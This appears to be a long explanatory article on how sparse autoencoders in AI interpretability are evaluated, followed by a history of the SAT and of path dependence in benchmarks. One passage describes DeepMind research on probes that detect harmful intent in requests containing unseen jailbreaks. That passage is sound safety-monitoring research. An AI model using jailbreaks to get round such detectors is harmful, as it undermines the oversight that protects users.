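Here x is the layer's activity, h is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The W and b terms are learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the example, a good SAE has one feature for each arrow. For a cat, the three comparisons give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. The second equation then rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. If a cat and a car appear together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The features for cat and car are both active, as they should be, but the reconstruction is half as strong as the original.

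Real SAEs have thousands or even a million features, and nobody tells them which concepts to look for. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activity and the rebuilt version. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few features at once. A larger λ penalizes feature strengths more heavily.

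### The early scores

Researchers judged SAEs partly by the quantities they had trained them on. Besides the reconstruction error, they reported L0, the average number of features active at once. They also replaced the layer's real activity with the reconstruction and measured how well the language model still predicted the next word. Its loss, which is lower when the predictions are better, gives a score called loss recovered:

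loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's activity, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. The formula is the same as MIB's faithfulness score for circuits, with the SAE in place of the circuit.

A fourth score measures how easy the features are to describe. A language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions.

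Using fewer active features makes an activation easier to read but leaves out detail, so there is a trade-off between low L0 and high loss recovered. In an invented example, the normal loss is 2.0 and the loss when zeros replace the activations is 12.0.

| SAE | L0 | Loss with the reconstruction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, large λ | 20 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Old design, small λ | 100 | 2.4 | 96% |
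| New design | 20 | 2.6 | 94% |

The old design can gain six points by using five times as many features, but the new design gains four without using any more, so a paper could present it as progress. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most new SAE designs aimed at this kind of improvement, and results on interpretability were often inconclusive or secondary.

### How a better score can hide a worse feature

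An SAE can improve this trade-off by learning less useful features. Suppose that, of every 100 words for mammals in a text, 20 are "pig". One SAE has a feature for mammals and another for pigs. "Pig" activates both and the other words activate one, so the average is 1.2 active features. A second SAE has a feature for "mammals except pigs", and its pig feature also encodes that a pig is a mammal. Each of these words now activates one feature, and the reconstruction is just as good. L0 has fallen from 1.2 to 1.0, so the second SAE can activate other features that reduce the loss without exceeding the first SAE's L0. But anyone who uses the "mammals except pigs" feature to detect mammals will miss a fifth of them.

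Real SAEs show what researchers call feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95 per cent of them and inexplicably miss the rest. Karvonen and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which an SAE has unlimited features but uses only one at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but those features would explain nothing.

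In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activity generated from features they had chosen, so the correct features were known. The Matching Pursuit SAE improved its reconstruction by using the noise from overlapping features, without learning the real features.

Loss recovered can also make the damage look small. In the table, the new design raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.6 and still scores 94 per cent, because the score compares it with inserting zeros, which does far more harm. Compared with a gentler replacement that raised the loss only to 4.0, the same SAE would score 70 per cent. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs into a single layer usually made a model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had worked on large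 SAEs at OpenAI, replied that comparison with zeros "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thought it was hard to convert the loss to computing power accurately, but agreed that nobody knew how to evaluate SAE quality.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to measure more of what people wanted from SAEs. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and scored them on eight metrics. These included the older scores and a test of absorption. Other tests measured whether an SAE could be used to remove the model's knowledge of biology, or to change one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. Another metric, sparse probing, measured how well a simple classifier could detect a concept, such as a profession, from only a few of the SAE's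 features.

The older scores predicted the other scores poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, did worse than two rival designs on the trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered, but at typical levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight metrics. The original design scored worst on loss recovered, but some of its less sparse versions did best when the classifier could use only one feature.

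Increasing the number of features had a similar effect. Both loss recovered and the automated ratings generally improved, so a researcher who used only these two older scores would have seen steady progress. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

SAEBench's own metrics then ran into trouble. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them, although he had helped to create the benchmark. He was most critical of the two it had introduced:

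- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false link, for instance because every doctor in its training data was a man. A researcher ablates the SAE features most associated with gender and checks how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classifiers, such as one for each profession. Ablating the features for one profession should harm its classifier and leave the others alone.

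Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activity with 16,384 known features. The table shows how well three metrics tracked the match between each SAE's features and the known ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The tests used features that the SAEs were large enough to learn.

| Metric | Using few features | Using many features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
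| TPP (10 or 500 features) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 features) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

With 500 features, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. Even with ten features, an artificial SAE that contained the right answers scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, SCR and TPP scores with 500 features fell during training, which would imply that SAEs are best before they learn anything. These results weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which had done well on both metrics. Their advantage on sparse probing and on the test of changing facts is more secure. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric.

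The audit also helps explain why reconstruction scores were attractive. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each three times from different random starting points, and scored them in 34 ways. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those were the old reconstruction metrics. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training. A researcher trying to make small improvements could therefore choose between precise scores that gave little information about usefulness and more relevant scores that were too noisy to show whether a small change had helped.

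### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEBench mostly compared SAEs with one another. Other researchers asked whether an SAE was better than doing without one.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activity. They tried probes with few examples, wrong labels, or new data unlike the training data, hoping that a few meaningful SAE features would be less misleading than thousands of raw numbers. But plain logistic regression on the raw activity did better, according to Chanin, whose most reliable metric uses their method and 113 datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) adds that SAEs at first seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods then got similar results. The team's follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE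 Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested steering, in which a researcher changes a model's internal activity to push its output towards a concept. Chanin reports that SAE features steered less well than asking for the concept in the prompt. They also did worse than a difference in means, which subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. This method needs labelled examples but no second network.

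At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on a safety-related task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and the test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The team expected a probe on a few SAE features to ignore superficial clues and so handle new jailbreaks better. Instead, ordinary linear probes were almost perfect and the SAE probes did worse. In 2025 the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this result. Three of its members, Arthur Conmy, Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda, had also worked on SAEBench, so the disappointment extended beyond people who had always doubted SAEs.

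Each of these comparisons gives the simpler method a description or labelled examples of the concept. These are fair tests for someone who already knows which concept to look for, but they do not measure how well an SAE finds concepts nobody thought to label.

### Readable features in random networks

A more basic problem with the automated ratings is that a high rating can't establish that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs find readable features even in language models with random weights. Such models have learned nothing about language, so the features must come from patterns in the text or from the SAE. Seven years earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had used random weights to expose the same fault in heatmaps.

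A 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues randomized the features instead of the language model. Chanin reports that these random features matched trained SAEs on automated ratings, sparse probing and editing the model's behaviour. Sparse probing was also the metric that did best in Chanin's audit. The two results are compatible because a metric can rank SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a high score to something that has learned very little.

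### What SAEs have done well

Some results do favor SAEs. In SAEBench, every SAE clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a classifier that used the same number of raw values from the layer. SAEs therefore concentrate information about a concept in fewer values, although this is unnecessary for a probe that can use the whole layer.

SAEs have also revealed features that people had missed. Researchers had studied InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons for years and had noticed gaps in the set. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the classifier's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. This work is closer to the original purpose of SAEs than detecting a concept chosen in advance, but curves are an unusually easy case because people already knew what the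 missing features should look like.

In a study by Paulo and Belrose that Chanin cites, SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Two researchers could therefore follow the same procedure and get largely different lists of what a model represents, which makes their discoveries harder to trust.

### Cammarata's essay

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the problem SAEs were meant to solve had been greatly overestimated. Cammarata works at the interpretability startup Goodfire and had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

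Cammarata began with the old examples. He now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both share. He also found that nothing later in the network uses the combination of unrelated dog neurons that had seemed to store information about cars for later use. Leiphone (雷峰网, 2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports his new explanation that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera.

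Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same. Researchers had once found almost no readable neurons in its last layer, but he now judged 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related functions. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

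He thinks most of the remaining confusion arises because neurons come to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the things it detects are unrelated.

This explanation may be too flexible, because almost any two things can be linked by enough small steps. Leiphone illustrates it with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers and then, one plausible step at a time, to dogs in flower fields and to broccoli. Watching a neuron during training can show whether those steps happened, but someone still has to decide whether the result counts as one function. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on such decisions and advises against using a single "cleanliness" score as a target.

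His most direct test of superposition, as Leiphone describes it, was to shrink one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrain the network. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have too few neurons, each of the ten should have responded to several unrelated concepts. Instead, each was still interpretable but covered a broader concept. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence about that layer, but it may be weaker evidence about language models, because superposition is supposed to work for concepts that rarely occur together, and most photographs contain many curves.

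### The evidence from language models

Goodfire published more detailed measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". They reported three main results:

1. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activity for each word raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.
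2. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the others.
3. From a short written description of a neuron, a language model could tell texts that activated it from random texts with 95 per cent accuracy. When neurons were active strongly, simulating them from their descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating them.

The third result goes further than the usual automated rating, because the simulated activity has to work inside the model. The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence, since random texts are easy to rule out and random features have done well on similar ratings. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. This agrees with *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which found clear examples of both single-purpose neurons and superposition in language models.

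*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, repeated the first measurement on 23 open models. It counted the neurons each model had to keep for each word, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Including an expert that is always switched on raised the share for Goodfire's model from 7.8 per cent to about 18. A person trying to follow one prediction in a large model would therefore have to keep track of a great many neurons, even if each one is readable.

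Other specialists were cautious. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Neither has an obvious reason to defend SAEs, since Potts co-authored AxBench and Nanda co-authored DeepMind's negative results. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

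A transformer may have superposition in some parts but not others. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass information, but not in the neurons inside the layers. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Goodfire studied those neurons, while the SAEs in SAEBench read the residual stream, so both groups could be correct about the part they examined.

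The same distinction limits what we can conclude from the existing comparisons. MIB found that SAE features did no better than neurons, which seems to support Cammarata, but its "neurons" were the individual values in a layer's output. Gorton's curve detectors are more direct evidence against him, because they come from the network he started with and were not apparent from single neurons. In his favor, Leiphone reports that he found SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

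Polysemantic neurons were also weaker evidence for superposition than many researchers assumed. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. In the simplest, the model has enough neurons for its concepts but spreads each concept across several of them. For example, two neurons can represent two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions do not interfere, but the first neuron responds to both concepts. An SAE, or any method that looks for directions, would be useful there even though there is no superposition.

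The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in Cammarata's title. Researchers probably did give up on neurons too early, and some of the improvement in SAE scores was progress on a problem they had overestimated. It is less clear that neurons are enough for what people wanted SAEs to do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results hold for the unusual inputs that matter most for safety. A good first step would be to repeat DeepMind's test on unfamiliar jailbreaks, using neurons instead of SAE features and comparing them with the same linear probes.

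## How did early standardized tests become hard to change?

Researchers have been scoring explanations of AI models for only about ten years, so it is hard to tell which of their early choices will last. Psychologists have been scoring people for much longer, and one well-documented case is the SAT, the American college admissions test first given in 1926. Its makers changed it freely for about fifteen years and much less over the next fifty.

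### From Binet to the Army Alpha

In 1904 the Paris school system hired the psychologist Alfred Binet to find pupils who were not benefiting from ordinary lessons and needed extra help. He and his colleague Théodore Simon published a test for this purpose in 1905. Binet later expressed the result as a "mental age", so a child who could do what most eight-year-olds could do had a mental age of eight.

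American psychologists turned this into a measure of a more permanent trait. They divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100 to get an intelligence quotient, or IQ. A ten-year-old with a mental age of eight has an IQ of 80. Lewis Terman of Stanford University published his version, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916 and presented its results as evidence of innate intelligence. He later claimed that a pupil's score would stay constant. *Made to Measure* (Hoff, 1999) reports that by 1922 at least one state was classifying high school pupils by intelligence tests alone.

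In 1917 the psychologist Robert Yerkes persuaded the US Army to let him test its recruits. Binet's test, created twelve years earlier to find children who needed help, required an examiner to sit with one child at a time. Yerkes needed a written test that large groups could take together. The result, the Army Alpha, was used to rank adults and was the first IQ test given on a mass scale.

*Lessons From the Past* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) describes a similar pattern in school examinations. Officials quickly used the first written tests of the mid-1800s to compare schools, although the tests weren't designed for that. But Boston, which printed uniform tests for its schools in 1845 and repeated them in 1846, had returned to mostly oral examinations by 1850. A city could still drop a test easily when few people elsewhere relied on its scores.

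### The first SAT

The College Board, an association of colleges founded in 1900, ran shared entrance examinations, mostly essays on school subjects. In 1925 it hired Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked with Yerkes, to develop an intelligence test for admissions. He adapted the Army Alpha, mainly by making it harder, as Frontline's *A Brief History of the SAT* explains.

On 23 June 1926, 8,040 candidates took the new test. They had 97 minutes for 315 questions in nine sections, including definitions, arithmetic, analogies and an artificial language. In one question, candidates had to find the next two numbers in the series 5, 15, 17, 51, 53. The answers are 159 and 161, because the series alternates between multiplying by three and adding two. As in the Army Alpha, candidates worked quickly through short puzzles that were not based on any school course.

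Brigham had used the Army results in 1923 to argue that some racial and national groups were less intelligent than others, a claim he retracted in 1930. *Carl Campbell Brigham, The Native Intelligence Hypothesis, and the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, published by the present-day test maker ETS, reports that by 1926, the year the SAT was first given, he already doubted whether it measured intelligence. He also warned colleges that year to treat the score only as a supplement to other records.

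The most detailed account of what happened next is *Conclusion: World War II, Incorporation, and the Final Ossification* (Hubin, 1988), the last chapter of a dissertation that draws on the test makers' archives. Until 1941, Brigham experimented with the content and form of the questions. Mathematics was "On, Off, Then On the SAT", according to a heading in Hubin's *The History of the SAT* (1988). Candidates also answered an experimental section.

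The scoring rule made this easy. The Board set a new scale each year with the formula

scaled score = 500 + 100 × (raw score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A score of 600 meant that a candidate was one standard deviation above that year's average, whatever the questions were. The average stayed at 500 even if Brigham replaced a whole section. The committee behind the first SAT told colleges that the test would not measure aptitude in "definite units constant from year to year".

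### How equating works and why it restricts change

This rule was unfair to anyone who took the test alongside unusually strong candidates. The problem became harder to ignore in 1938, when the Board began holding the SAT twice a year and set the average of each session to 500. Dorans (2002), in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*, writes that the Board first linked two sessions through shared questions in 1940, for the verbal section only. In 1941, under pressure from admissions officers who wanted to compare candidates from different years, the Board began equating all versions of the test, adjusting the scores so that they could be compared on one scale. Until 1995 every verbal score was tied, directly or through other versions, to the 10,654 students who took the SAT in April 1941. The mathematics scale dated from 1942.

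Angoff (1971) gives the test makers' own account of the method in *The College Board Admissions Testing Program*. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The test makers include some questions from the old version in the new one.
2. They compare the two groups on the shared questions. The old group averaged 12 correct answers and the new group averages 13, so the new group is slightly stronger.
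3. They estimate how the new group would have done on the whole of the old version. The old group averaged 60 on it. If each extra point on the shared questions usually goes with four extra points on the whole test, the new group would have averaged 64.
4. They match the two versions. The new group actually averages 63 on the new version, so that version is slightly harder, and a 63 on it is worth a 64 on the old one.
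5. They convert the result to the old scale. If 60 was worth 500 and the standard deviation was 20, then 64 is worth 520.

Under the earlier rule, the average candidate in the new group would have received 500. (The real procedure also allows for differences in how widely the scores are spread.)

Step 3 works only if both versions test the same abilities. Suppose the test makers replaced half the questions with an essay. The shared questions would show that the new group was better at analogies, but not how well the old group would have done on the essay. Angoff explains that new versions had to be "closely parallel" for the method to work. By the 1960s, test makers followed detailed rules on the number of questions at each level of difficulty, the subjects of the reading passages and the division of 19 analogy questions among four areas of knowledge. Angoff concedes that these numbers were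 matters of judgement. A different division might have been just as good, but once the test makers had chosen one, later versions had to match it.

Small errors in equating add up. If each link has a typical error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the typical error after n links is 5 × √n. After 25 links it is 25 points, which matches Angoff's figure. To limit this error, the test makers linked each new version to two older ones and averaged the results, which tied the new version even more closely to its predecessors.

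The Board also came to depend on the SAT to scale its Achievement Tests, which covered school subjects. It set the average score on each Achievement Test equal to the SAT average of the candidates who took that test, so a change to the SAT scale would have affected those tests too. This is similar to what David called technical interrelatedness between keyboards and typists.

### Machine scoring and the end of the essays

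Marking by hand was too slow for very many candidates. In 1928 the psychologist Ben Wood, who had seen the problem in New York's state examinations, wrote to ten business equipment makers. Thomas Watson of IBM telephoned him, provided three truckloads of machines and hired him as a consultant, but these machines were also too slow. Reynold Johnson, a science teacher in Michigan, found the solution. Pencil marks conduct electricity, so a machine could detect an answer by passing a current through the mark. IBM hired Johnson in 1934.

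By 1941 machines scored the entire SAT. They could not grade written solutions, so the test dropped mathematics problems without answer choices for more than fifty years. In 1953 Arthur Traxler, a testing specialist who admired the machine, worried that its fixed answer positions had forced tests into "a kind of strait jacket".

The Board dropped its essay examinations at the end of 1941. Critics already had good reasons to dislike them. Wood recalled friends who swapped papers while marking at the same table and found that one had given an A where the other had given a D. Henry Chauncey, a Harvard dean who promoted the SAT, remembered a student from Milwaukee who was near the top of a class of more than 500 but failed all four of his essay examinations. The student did well on the SAT and went on to get As and Bs in college. Chauncey blamed schools that had not prepared their pupils for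 those particular examinations.

The official reason for ending the essays was the war. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, colleges began admitting students all year round, and the Board replaced a week of June examinations with a single day of tests in April. But Henry Dyer, later a vice president of ETS, recalled that three of the Board's leaders were already discussing the change before they heard about the attack. Hubin concludes that the essays would have ended anyway and that the war gave the Board an excuse. In July 1942 the Board's secretary wrote privately that the essays would "probably never" return, and after the war the colleges were satisfied without them.

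### A single testing agency

Harvard's president, James Conant, had used the SAT to choose scholarship students since 1934. In 1937 he called for one national agency to run the country's main educational tests. Brigham opposed the idea because he feared that such an agency would put marketing ahead of research, and that large samples and established norms would stop the test from developing. Rethinking Schools' *SAT + ETS = $$$* adds that Brigham doubted Conant and Chauncey could make an unbiased intelligence test.

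The 1937 plan failed. Brigham died in 1943, and after the war the Carnegie Foundation asked Conant to lead a committee on a similar plan. Dyer warned in a confidential memorandum that a national agency would lose touch with schools and colleges, but the warning had no effect. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) received its charter on 19 December 1947. The number of students taking the SAT rose from about 81,000 in 1951 to 805,500 in 1961, while the test hardly changed.

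Harvard Magazine (1999) cautions against crediting a few men with the spread of testing, which is a reason not to treat Brigham's death as the turning point. Something like the SAT would probably have spread without Conant. Intelligence tests were already well established in the 1920s, a government programme sent huge numbers of veterans to college, and other people were building their own testing companies. The Iowa tests, which began separately in 1929, also relied mainly on questions that were quick to mark.

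The stronger evidence is about what happened to a test once many people used it. During the war, the Board's psychologists in Princeton produced 133 tests for the US Navy alone. Some of the military tests checked whether a person could do a particular task, such as assembling a weapon, instead of ranking everyone on a scale. Hubin calls this work creative and contrasts it with the static SAT. The same organization could develop new kinds of tests when it did not have to keep new scores comparable with old ones.

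Conant later had doubts. In 1967 he asked colleges for "more emphasis on school records and less emphasis on examinations", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Asks Stress On School Records* (1967). That same decade, the University of California, which had long selected students by their school records alone, began to require the SAT.

### The theory of construct validity

In 1947 three psychologists complained that research on intelligence tests had mostly examined how well the tests agreed with one another, how consistent their results were and how well they predicted things like grades. A correlation with grades may be enough for a college that only wants to predict them, but it cannot by itself show that a test measures "scholastic aptitude", because there is no agreed measure of aptitude to compare the test with.

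In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers should set out a theory of how the hidden quality a test is meant to measure relates to things they can observe, and then test the theory's predictions. For example, a theory of aptitude might predict that a few weeks of coaching will barely change a student's score. If coaching raises scores a lot, the test may be measuring something else, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed. On this view, a test's validity depends on a whole body of evidence, and researchers have to revise their judgment of it as results come in.

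The theory gave researchers a better way to question the SAT, but the practical reasons for keeping the test the same remained. In 1963 the ETS researcher William Coffman acknowledged that the test had changed little since its early years, but he defended this stability because it had allowed ETS to collect data that helped people interpret individual scores. The College Board stopped calling the SAT an aptitude test only in the 1990s, when it replaced "Aptitude" with "Assessment" and then decided the letters would no longer stand for anything.

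### The 1995 scale and later redesigns

By 1961 the test makers knew the scale was out of date. The statistician Samuel Wilks, who reviewed it for ETS, wrote that the 1941 candidates had "hardly more than an historical interest" for people using the scores. Most of those candidates had applied to a small group of selective eastern colleges, and the Board's membership had since grown from 44 colleges to 350. Yet Wilks recommended keeping the scale and trying harder to hold it constant. He thought that changing the format, the types of question or the way the Board reported scores would cause "intolerable" confusion among people used to them.

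The problem had worsened by 1990, when the average score was about 425 on the verbal section and 475 on mathematics. A student who scored 450 on both was above average in verbal and below average in mathematics. Many people thought the average total was 1000, when it was closer to 900. At the top of the scale, leaving a single question unanswered could lower a student's score by 30 or 40 points.

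In April 1995 the College Board recentred the SAT scale, using about a million students who were due to finish school in 1990 as the new reference group. This brought the average on both sections close to 500. It did not change anyone's rank or make the questions easier, but it did change how a group's verbal and mathematical scores compared. Girls, for example, seemed better at mathematical than verbal reasoning on the old scale but better at verbal reasoning on the new one.

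Dorans, a statistician at ETS, describes "fairly widespread and robust" resistance to the change. People who followed trends in the scores had to rethink their conclusions, and critics accused the Board of "dumbing down the test". The Board ran a large information campaign and marked the new scores with an R until 2001. It kept the familiar range of 200 to 800, though some measurement specialists argued that it should have chosen new numbers to avoid confusion. Dorans thinks the change had lasting benefits and that the confusion soon passed. If he is right, Wilks overestimated the disruption that changing the scale would cause, and the test makers put up with a known fault for 34 years partly because of that mistake.

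The content also began to change more. Mathematics questions without listed answers returned in 1995, according to Harvard Gazette's *A century of the SAT* (2026). In 2001 Richard Atkinson, president of the University of California system, proposed that its colleges stop requiring the SAT. Two years later the College Board announced that it would add an essay, which lasted from 2005 to 2021. The timing of the announcement suggests, but does not prove, that the threat of losing a very large customer helped. Andrew Ho, a testing researcher at Harvard, considers the redesign of the 2010s the most significant because it replaced many of the puzzles and vocabulary words with material closer to what students learn in school.

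### Test-optional admissions

A college can stop requiring a test without waiting for a better one. Bowdoin College did so in 1969, but few others followed for decades. In 2019, 55 per cent of US colleges still required scores from the SAT or its rival, the ACT. Then the pandemic forced the College Board to cancel test sessions, and only 4 per cent required scores from students entering in autumn 2022, according to Smithsonian magazine's *100 Years Ago, Students Across the U.S. Took the First SAT* (2026). The change came quickly once outside events affected everyone together, as it did when Britain's small coal wagons were replaced.

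The move away from requiring test scores has partly reversed. Dozens of universities have restored the requirement, including MIT, Stanford and, in 2024, Harvard. But for autumn 2026, fewer than 10 per cent of about 2,300 colleges require scores, while about 2,000 make them optional and about 80 do not accept them. Even so, around two million graduating students, more than half, still take the SAT each year.

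In May 2026, more than 1,500 University of California faculty members signed a letter asking to bring back entrance tests for applicants in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They wrote that some students needed to relearn middle-school mathematics. This is evidence of a real problem, but we can't tell from the letter how much of it was caused by dropping the tests and how much by the schooling children missed during the pandemic.

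### The case from prediction

Perhaps the SAT lasted simply because it works. In recent reports, the College Board finds that scores predict students' average grades over four years of college and whether they graduate on time, especially when combined with high school grades. The Board earns about $200 million to $300 million a year from the test, so it has a financial interest in this finding, but others partly agree. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Smithsonian magazine that the SAT predicts first-year grades "pretty well".

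It is less clear how much the SAT adds to high school grades as a predictor. In Saul Geiser and Roger Studley's analysis of University of California students, published in the early 2000s, the two together explained 20.8 per cent of the variation in first-year grades, a correlation of about 0.46. Such figures understate the test's value because colleges had already turned away many applicants with low scores. The SAT's correlation with first-year grades has also changed slightly over time. Marco, Crone and colleagues (1990), in *Trends in SAT Content and Statistical Characteristics*, cite estimates that it rose by about 0.05 in the early 1970s and fell by about the same amount by the mid-1980s.

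A study published in March 2026 covered nearly 200 selective private colleges that had made test scores optional before the pandemic. The change did not affect the share of students who returned for a second year or graduated within six years. This counts against the claim that colleges need to require the test. But many applicants would still have submitted scores, so the study does not show what would happen if colleges ignored them.

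Harvard gave a different reason for requiring test scores again. Children of the richest 1 per cent of Americans are 13 times as likely as children from low-income families to score at least 1300 out of 1600 on the SAT, or the equivalent on the ACT. But the economist Raj Chetty argues that recommendation letters, essays and extracurricular activities are even more prone to such biases, and that scores help colleges find promising students at schools with fewer resources. If so, a test can be useful for admissions even though scores partly reflect family income.

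Prediction explains why a college would want some test better than it explains why the SAT stayed so similar for so long, because another kind of test predicted grades about as well. Geiser and Studley also examined the College Board's own subject tests, the successors of the Achievement Tests. Together with high school grades, the subject tests explained 22.2 per cent of the variation in first-year grades, compared with 20.8 per cent for high school grades and the SAT. Adding the SAT to high school grades and the subject tests raised the figure by only 0.1 percentage points. The journalist Nicholas Lemann, who wrote a history of the SAT, told Education Next (2025) that the main admissions test should have been a subject test, because students would then see that the way to do well is to study their course material.

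## Has interpretability been locked in the same way?

The SAT changed little for decades because its users wanted scores they could compare across years, scoring machines could mark only some kinds of question, and many colleges relied on the same test. Researchers who score explanations of AI models face some of the same pressures. However, no college or testing agency requires them to use a particular metric, and the evidence of lock-in is stronger for one popular task than for any metric.

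### Earlier warnings about path dependence in AI

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare IQ tests with machine learning benchmarks in *Making Intelligence*. They name path dependence as a risk the two share, along with the choice of tasks and of what counts as validity. In their IQ example, a school gives more resources to pupils with high scores. Those pupils then do better on later tests, so the first test seems to have predicted a result that it helped to cause.

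They think benchmarks can do something similar. If a benchmark suits one type of model, that type attracts money, software and researchers' time, and its scores rise further. Their main example is the transformer, the design behind most language models. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which transformers do well. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how good other designs would be after the same investment. The example therefore shows how a benchmark could favour one design, but not how much GLUE favoured transformers.

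In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) provide historical evidence from interviews, archives and publication counts. In the mid-1980s, an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to measure what his small speech recognition budget achieved. He proposed awarding grants through contests, won by the program that was most accurate on unseen data. Such contests spread to other parts of AI, and a high score gradually became a condition for publishing at the main conferences. In 2012, a neural network won a well-known image recognition contest by a wide margin. Publications on neural networks then soared, while those on rival methods stagnated. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture and attribute it partly to benchmarking, because the safest way to get a record score is to slightly improve the current winner.

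Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks were not enough to produce lock-in. Several families of methods competed on benchmarks for about 25 years before neural networks took over. Koch and Peterson say the last factor was the distribution of resources: neural networks kept improving with more data and computing power, and a few large companies had most of both.

A model can also win a benchmark more or less by chance. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. On a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, leaving out one task changed the winner in two of the four cases they list. They also found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed an improvement to pretrained language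 models used GLUE.

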